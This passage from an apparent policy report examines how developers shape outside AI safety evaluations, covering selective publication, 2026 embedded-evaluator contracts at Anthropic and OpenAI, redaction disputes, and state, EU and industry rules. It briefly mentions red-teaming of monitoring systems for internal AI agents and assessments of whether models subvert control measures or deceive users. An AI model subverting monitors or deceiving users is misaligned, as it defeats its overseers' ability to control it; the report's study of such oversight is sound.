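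Medicine also has regulators, large numbers of studies and many researchers who can buy a drug without the manufacturer's permission. Most AI evaluators who take no fee still need access from the developer, so a comparison of paid and unpaid evaluations might find little difference even if both were too lenient. Applying the ratio of 1.27 to AI reports would therefore be a mistake. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is also from another industry, but it is closer to AI auditing because it changed who chose and paid the auditors.

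### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer can gain a favourable report without influencing any evaluator if it can choose which report to publish. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of three evaluators would flag it with probability 0.8. If they judge independently, the probability that all three flag it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The probability that the developer gets at least one favourable report is therefore

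1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. With one evaluator it would have been 20%. All three evaluators are honest and fairly good at their work, but a developer that hides the other reports more than doubles its chance of making the dangerous model look safe.

More evaluators make the problem worse if the developer controls publication, and can make it better if they all publish. Suppose each evaluator also wrongly flags a safe model with probability 0.1. The result then depends heavily on the rule for combining the reports:

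| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
| The developer needs one favourable report out of three | 49% | 0.1% |
| All three publish and the majority decides | 10% | 3% |
| All three publish and the model needs three favourable reports | 1% | 27% |

Majority voting catches more dangerous models than a single evaluator does, and stops fewer safe ones. Requiring three favourable reports catches nearly every dangerous model but also stops more than a quarter of safe ones, so developers would have fair grounds to complain.

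Many real evaluators use similar methods and may miss the same danger, so their verdicts are not fully independent. If all three always reached the same verdict, a dangerous model would pass 20% of the time under every rule. Additional reports would then benefit neither the developer nor the public.

No public evidence shows that a developer has bought several safety reports and hidden the bad ones. Hiding bad reports this way is harder because there are few evaluators and many specialise. A developer that dislikes SecureBio's biology results cannot get a substitute from a company that tests hacking. Some arrangements would still allow it. Under Scale AI's agreement with the US institute, developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

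Developers can also choose between evaluators more easily as more companies offer the same tests. Instead of paying for three reports, a developer might hire only the evaluator with the most lenient record, and there would then be no unfavourable report to find.

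## The 2026 agreements that place outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators can read the training records and ask the engineers how a model was trained, while evaluators who receive only the finished model have to infer this from its answers. Donors cannot buy this access. But embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises and under its contract, so how much the public learns depends heavily on the contract's terms.

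### The September pledges

Dario Amodei made his pledge in a 12 September essay that called for slower AI development. He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. On the same day, Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

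A developer could let an evaluator read every record but publish nothing, which would help the company fix its problems without informing the public. Freedom to publish would also be of little use to an evaluator who saw too little to have much to report.

On 22 September OpenAI said outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch. It named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The company also published seven principles for this work, which include time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a model generally behaves, which users may need to know at once.

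Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator that month. The two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings.

### Short visits before the pledges

Both companies had already given evaluators internal access on a smaller scale. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August.

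According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the researchers in the OpenAI exercise gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, though they had been free to do so in some earlier evaluations. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether the researchers left something out as unimportant or OpenAI removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

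The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed why a short visit may not be enough. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

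Three investigators on site for six days work 18 person-days. Apollo Research later arranged for six people to work at OpenAI for four months, or about 520 person-days. The extra time gives evaluators more chances to notice gaps in the records, ask again and check important passages themselves, though it does not replace missing records.

### The October talks over editorial control

By early October the companies were negotiating contracts with evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, just over three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. According to one of the sources, the two sides discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one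 developer from working at another at the same time.

Neither company fully denied the report. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said redacting confidential information was its standard practice, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood had not been free to make such disclosures in the summer exercise.

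Reuters relied on anonymous sources, so its account is weaker evidence than a signed contract. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October, and a week later the company announced terms with METR that did not include a veto. The earlier demands may have been opening positions that evaluators bargained down.

Reuters also noted that AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible share listings. A company about to sell shares has reason to guard its trade secrets and perhaps to avoid an alarming report. Reuters did not name any investor who had asked for the restrictions.

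### The signed terms

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

The French technology site Clubic described Anthropic's terms with METR. The main sources for OpenAI's terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details on Apollo. In the table, a dash marks a term that these accounts don't specify.

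| Agreement | Duration and staff | Models and records open | Contact with employees | Who pays | Who approves staff | Redaction and veto | Right to disclose limits | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Roughly what in-house risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR takes no fee | — | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | May say that cuts went too far | — |
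| Anthropic and Faculty | — | — | — | Anthropic | — | Anthropic reserves approval of new evaluators' reports | — | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | — | — | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | May explain redactions and refused statements | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
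| OpenAI and METR | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | METR takes no fee | — | — | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | May report refused requests and the effect of redactions | OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee |
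| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | — | — | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

METR can see most things at Anthropic unless they fall under a listed exception. Outside evaluators at OpenAI can see a listed set of items and have to ask for anything else. This difference matters most when evaluators find an unexpected problem. METR can usually investigate it on its own, while an evaluator at OpenAI may have to explain what it wants and why, and the company can refuse.

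OpenAI's arrangement with METR also looked less settled than the others. The company wrote that it "intended" to conduct two assessments with METR and had only "preliminarily agreed" to the second, a test of its monitoring systems. In the first, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and could set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones.

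### METR's freedom to publish on Anthropic

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's level of risk, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR's position was weaker when it reviewed the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

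Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. METR also separates its teams, so its researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work. These measures address the same fear of leaks raised in the October talks, without giving Anthropic control over METR's conclusions.

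METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The first, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, came out on 20 October 2026, at least 50 days after the report. The second, on the risks of automated research, came out on 5 November, at least 66 days after the report.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but that the study still raised concern among researchers about how close companies were to AI that improves itself. METR's reservations about the redactions were about how much the public could check, and do not imply that it disagreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk.

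Other evaluators get less freedom. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, the evaluator carries out specific investigations with whatever access Anthropic grants, and publishes only with the company's consent.
- In the middle tier, it sees more and publishes freely, apart from redactions in the agreed categories.
- In the top tier, it also gets access close to an employee's.

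METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio broader access and publication rights after that review. It first wants to check that newer partners can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

A trial period is reasonable, but an evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic while the company can still block its reports. This is an inference from incentives, and METR's history counts against it, because METR reached the top tier despite having publicly criticised Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

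### Results that Transluce cannot publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff will examine at least one such model, including its raw reasoning.

The ban covers good and bad results alike, so OpenAI cannot use it to hide an embarrassing result on an internal model while publishing a flattering one. But the published results may still make OpenAI's models look safer than they are, because developers tend to release the models that do well in tests. This can happen without anyone changing a score or hiding a report because of its findings. Suppose four models deceive their users in 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% of test cases, and the company shelves the worst. The three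 released models average 2%, while all four average 4%.

A withdrawn model may still be dangerous inside the company. If OpenAI kept one, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, for internal use and Transluce tested it, the public would not see the results. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, would see them because Transluce will send it the complete, unredacted findings.

The terms let Transluce tell the public about other limits. It can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal therefore has some downside for OpenAI, especially if the request was plainly relevant. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee.

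Transluce describes the six-week pilot as a first step and warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. By then OpenAI will know what the pilot found, and it could respond to unwelcome findings by offering less access, though public reporting might also make that harder.

### What employees can tell Apollo

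Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. Engineers may know about odd behaviour that never made it into a report, but Apollo is allowed to discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation, NPR reports.

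Apollo also faces a restriction on using what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if it itself found the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise it would need an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the fact. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said.

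Requiring confirmation is reasonable, because an engineer may misremember something or know only part of the story. But readers learn very little from a refusal. OpenAI might decline to confirm a claim because it is false, involves a trade secret or is embarrassing, and Apollo may be unable to tell readers which. The rule would be fairer if OpenAI had to state the type of reason each time it declined.

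Apollo can also report on its own working conditions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may redact confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge those conclusions. It plans two public reports, one on what behaviour training rewards and one on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion.

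### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and a third employee. CNBC reported that the company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak said they were dismissed over their contacts with evaluators. OpenAI disputes their explanation.

The two accounts may overlap, because an employee who gave an evaluator confidential material without permission would have broken company policy by communicating with an evaluator. The important questions are whether OpenAI would have punished the same disclosure to someone else as harshly, and whether the employees had an approved way to raise the problem. Neither side's public statements to CNBC settle these questions.

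Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and to third parties. He worried that people would stop talking to evaluators and that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". His account of his colleagues' fears is second-hand, and he has a personal stake in the dispute.

Apollo's terms may not reassure any employees who are afraid to talk. The list of authorised staff tells some employees that they may speak to Apollo, but anyone not on it cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. This may deter people who want to report a problem their managers would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

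### Evaluators with other commercial ties

Anthropic says embedded evaluators should hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of Faculty's work, which covers simulated attacks, tests of safeguards and evaluations of whether models behave as intended. According to CNBC, Anthropic justified the direct payment by citing "the importance and urgency of this work". Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

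Anthropic has also begun talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Nvidia was among the business partners that arranged to buy Anthropic shares alongside Anthropic's stock market listing. If Hugging Face became an evaluator, its parent company would profit from Anthropic's success, which seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule on independence. The talks may not produce an agreement, and there is no evidence that Nvidia has tried to use them to influence an evaluation.

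Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to a technical service than an audit. Its researchers will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked "a lot like" contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

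### Criticism and the companies' answers

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly compared it with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the non-profit safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

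Access to Slack would be valuable because messages written at the time can show what staff knew about a problem and when, including early doubts that formal documents often leave out. But Slack also contains personal remarks and commercial plans unrelated to safety, so OpenAI could reasonably limit evaluators to certain channels or subjects. That does not justify excluding them from Slack entirely, particularly since Anthropic handles similar concerns with a short list of exceptions.

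OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also said the programme supported its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September.

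Mowshowitz accepted that the programme plausibly met those commitments, but not that it met Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomed it because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and he thought the evaluators were good choices. His assessment of the announcement seems fair. The programme gives outsiders more time and more internal records than the summer visits did, but they can talk only to approved staff, so they have less access than an ordinary employee.

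### The December dispute with Apollo

Less than a month after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what the agreement meant. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". That part was reinforcement learning.

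Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. By his account, evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong, and that neither side identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

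OpenAI had asked Apollo to assess four claims, and records from a single training run would bear on them unequally:

| Claim Apollo is to assess | What one training run could show |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Much of the evidence, but only for that run |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Some evidence, if Apollo can test the saved checkpoints |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Very little, because this requires records of employees using the models |
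| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Some evidence, but only for behaviour in training |

Chen's answer is therefore strongest if the run is only a starting point. OpenAI's announcement did divide Apollo's work into two stages, which fits Chen's phrase "initial access". But for the first stage alone, OpenAI promised selected public and unreleased models, as well as checkpoints and training data. If OpenAI has since limited that stage to one run, Meinke's complaint seems justified even if more access is due later.

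Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Its researchers expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's terms allow it to publish such a report and explain why. OpenAI could therefore limit the evidence but would have difficulty presenting the result as favorable. Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating in early December, and neither had set a date for the final report.

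## Laws, standards and funding schemes that limit commercial influence

Anthropic and OpenAI largely set the terms for their embedded evaluators, and either company can offer narrower terms next time. A law, an industry standard or an outside source of money could take away some of that freedom. The effect of each safeguard can be judged by whether it fixes when testing happens, who chooses the tests, who pays, and what the developer or evaluator must publish.

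A dash marks a point that published summaries of a measure do not specify.

| Safeguard | Does it fix when testing happens? | Who chooses the tests? | Who pays? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Report due around release | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Normally the developer | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| California SB 53 | Report due by release; no minimum test period | Developer | Developer | Safety policy, summary of risk assessments, role of outside evaluators |
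| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | — | — | — | A state registry of AI auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | No minimum test period | Developer | Developer | Safety policy |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028, not tied to a launch | Auditor checks compliance | Developer | Summary of the audit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | — | Licensed bodies, against set criteria | — | — |
| White House accord | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
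| AEF-1 standard | Suggests 20 business days or more | By agreement | Developer may not control the evaluator financially | Terms of the evaluation and conflicts of interest |
| Evaluators' public letter | No | Evaluator, using reasonable methods | No payment may depend on the findings | Findings and evidence, with limited redactions |
| UK and US government evaluators | By agreement | Government and developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | Varies by agreement |
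| Pooled fund (proposed) | No | Fund picks the evaluator and approves methods | Developers, through the fund | — |

These measures cover the publication of evaluations better than their timing or choice. None of the laws sets a minimum testing period, so a developer that promised a distributor an early launch could give its testers only four days and still comply.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide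 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), that developers can follow to comply. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

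Developers that follow the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it in the EU. They can take up to 15 more business days if they are acting in good faith and supply an interim report. The full report stays with the AI Office, but developers publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave commercially sensitive information out of the summary.

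According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires tests by independent outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption spares companies a full outside test of every minor update. The second is easier to abuse, because the developer sets the terms it offers evaluators. If a company gives them five days' notice and demands a veto over their report, it may well find nobody willing to do the work.

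The effect of these rules also depends heavily on who counts as an independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the AI Office held on this question. If the Commission accepts evaluators that do other business with the developer, a firm in Accenture's position could qualify as independent.

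The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model. The Act mentions access through the developer's online interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules extend this to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed the draft partly because it would reduce the scope for long legal disputes over access.

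Unlike the embedded agreements at OpenAI, the draft would not let a developer withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. It would apply only to the Commission's own evaluations, so an evaluator such as METR would still need the developer's consent unless the Commission appointed it.

### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a policy on catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The policy must describe how the company uses outside evaluators, but the company does not have to use any.

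A large developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Google would probably break this rule if it released a model covered by the law today and published the safety report weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The law could also prevent a delay like the 35 days between Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat and OpenAI's publication of the GPT-4 system card. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use or for combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Supplying a model to a distributor that builds it into a search engine seems to fit that definition. OpenAI would then have to publish a report when Microsoft received the model for that purpose, though no court appears to have tested this reading.

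Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, and investigators can later obtain it, but these requirements do not help with tests the company never ran.

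New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their safety policies and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

Illinois went further on outside checks with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits each year and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developer still hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to want the contract renewed. Because the audits are annual, a model could also go on sale months before anyone audits the company's work on it.

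In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a company followed the rules and its own commitments. The auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised, but not test the model independently. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that endorsed the Illinois bill, distinguishes four levels of audit. The lowest is a review of limited length, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An audit at the lowest level would give the public much less assurance. According to MINT Research, the institute argues that credible audits need deep access to non-public information.

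California's Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations". These bodies would assess AI models, their risks and their safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a vote of 67 to 6 in the state Assembly on 30 August, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives 9 September as the date the bill became law. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

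Both laws could help a buyer or regulator tell a serious evaluator from a poor one. Based on NPR's later reporting, neither law appears to require developers to hire an evaluator. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, CNBC reports.

The penalties in the state laws are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of Senate Bill 53, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual turnover under the EU's AI Act would be about $1.3 billion.

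A company could easily earn more than the Californian fine by launching several days before its report is ready. But fines for separate violations can add up, and a public finding that a company hid a danger might drive customers away. A false safety report could also become evidence in other lawsuits. The state laws probably work mainly through these effects.

### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

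The FRONTIER Act would bring verification bodies into federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the scheme behind the bill, the government licenses these independent organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria.

Fathom, the non-profit that proposed the scheme in 2025, helped draft the bill. According to CNBC, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the bill's sponsors that the company supported the provision on verification bodies. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such bodies. A company may support a licensing scheme because one federal rule is easier to follow than many state ones, or because it expects to choose a lenient evaluator from the licensed list.

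How much the bill would limit commercial influence depends on who chooses each developer's evaluator. If a government office did, evaluators would not gain business by being lenient. If developers chose from licensed bodies, licensing would exclude incompetent firms, but the remaining firms would still compete for the same few clients.

The closest thing the United States currently has to a national rule is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

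Reuters reports that the accord is one page long and does not explain how to conduct the outside reviews. A company could satisfy it with a week of testing by a firm of its choice, without publishing anything. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are far more detailed than the accord requires.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The 19-page document sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR used AEF-1 in its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI.

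The AEF-1 standard requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including any shares that the developer or its competitors hold in them, and say whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. Readers can use the published answers to compare evaluations and notice, for example, a test much shorter than the standard suggests.

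In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the standard misses many common conflicts. He points out that the question about employment covers only simultaneous jobs, so someone who left the developer last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

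One of the people who worked on METR's 2026 study of Anthropic's research was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks itself, which was more than the checklist required, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning the talks.

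AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard but could continue the work. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

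The forum could easily close some of these gaps by adding a few lines to its checklist about jobs and consulting in the last four years, current job talks and control by rivals. A strict ban on former employees would be harder to justify, since few people outside the developers have the necessary skills.

The checklist can do less about an evaluator's wish to test the developer's next model, and the standard does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026) objected in an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that many of the forum's members have the same donors and that the same people sit on several of their boards. Such a group may write a standard that is lenient about ties its members share, although it also knows better than most outsiders what developers try to put into a contract.

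### The evaluators' letter

The forum published an open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives' pledges on embedded evaluators. More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Accenture would have difficulty meeting this condition at Anthropic.
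2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. A developer could then less easily hide an alarming result behind one favourable report.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. Developers could redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
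4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that will continue after a critical report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Data belonging to customers and other outsiders would be an exception.

The third condition is a sensible compromise on trade secrets because it lets a developer protect a training method without giving it approval over the report's conclusions. But "intellectual property" is a broad term, and the letter does not specify who decides whether a redaction qualifies. An outside arbitrator bound by confidentiality could settle such disputes.

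The fourth condition is the hardest to meet by contract, because a developer that promises not to sue an evaluator can still decide not to invite it back. An evaluator would be fully protected only if someone other than the developer chose who tested the next model.

The letter sets no minimum testing period and has no legal force. Its signatories have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a respected evaluator has few to choose from. If all of them insisted on editorial control, the developer would have to agree or use a less credible firm. Getting every evaluator to insist on it probably becomes harder as more companies enter the market.

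### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are publicly funded, but neither government has a general legal right to test an unreleased model. The US body, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release.

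When a government institute tests a model by agreement, the developer keeps much of the control it has over private evaluators. It can send the model late, as may have happened when the UK institute ran out of time for some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. An institute may also have agreed not to publish confidential material, and it has to keep dangerous details secret. Some results therefore reach only the developer and the government. The tests can still improve safety if the developer fixes the problems they find before launch, but customers and investors can't check whether it did.

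The UK's AISI describes an outside evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's abilities and weaknesses, so the choice of version and date matters as much for a government as for anyone else. A government may also have commercial interests, such as wanting its country's AI companies to grow or wanting to use their models itself. CNBC reported that Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", which suggests that the US government is unlikely to press them hard for access.

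Government bodies can also limit developers' influence by writing the evaluation methods and holding the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind data, meaning questions the developers have not seen. Developers therefore cannot train on the questions, or privately test several versions of a model on them and pick the best. In the FrontierMath dispute, by contrast, OpenAI owned most of the questions.

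An international network of government institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to the UK's AISI. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to state exactly what they measured, how they measured it, and how far the results apply elsewhere. If a developer's lawyers wanted to remove such details, an evaluator could cite the guidance as normal practice but could not force the developer to agree.

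### A common fund for evaluations

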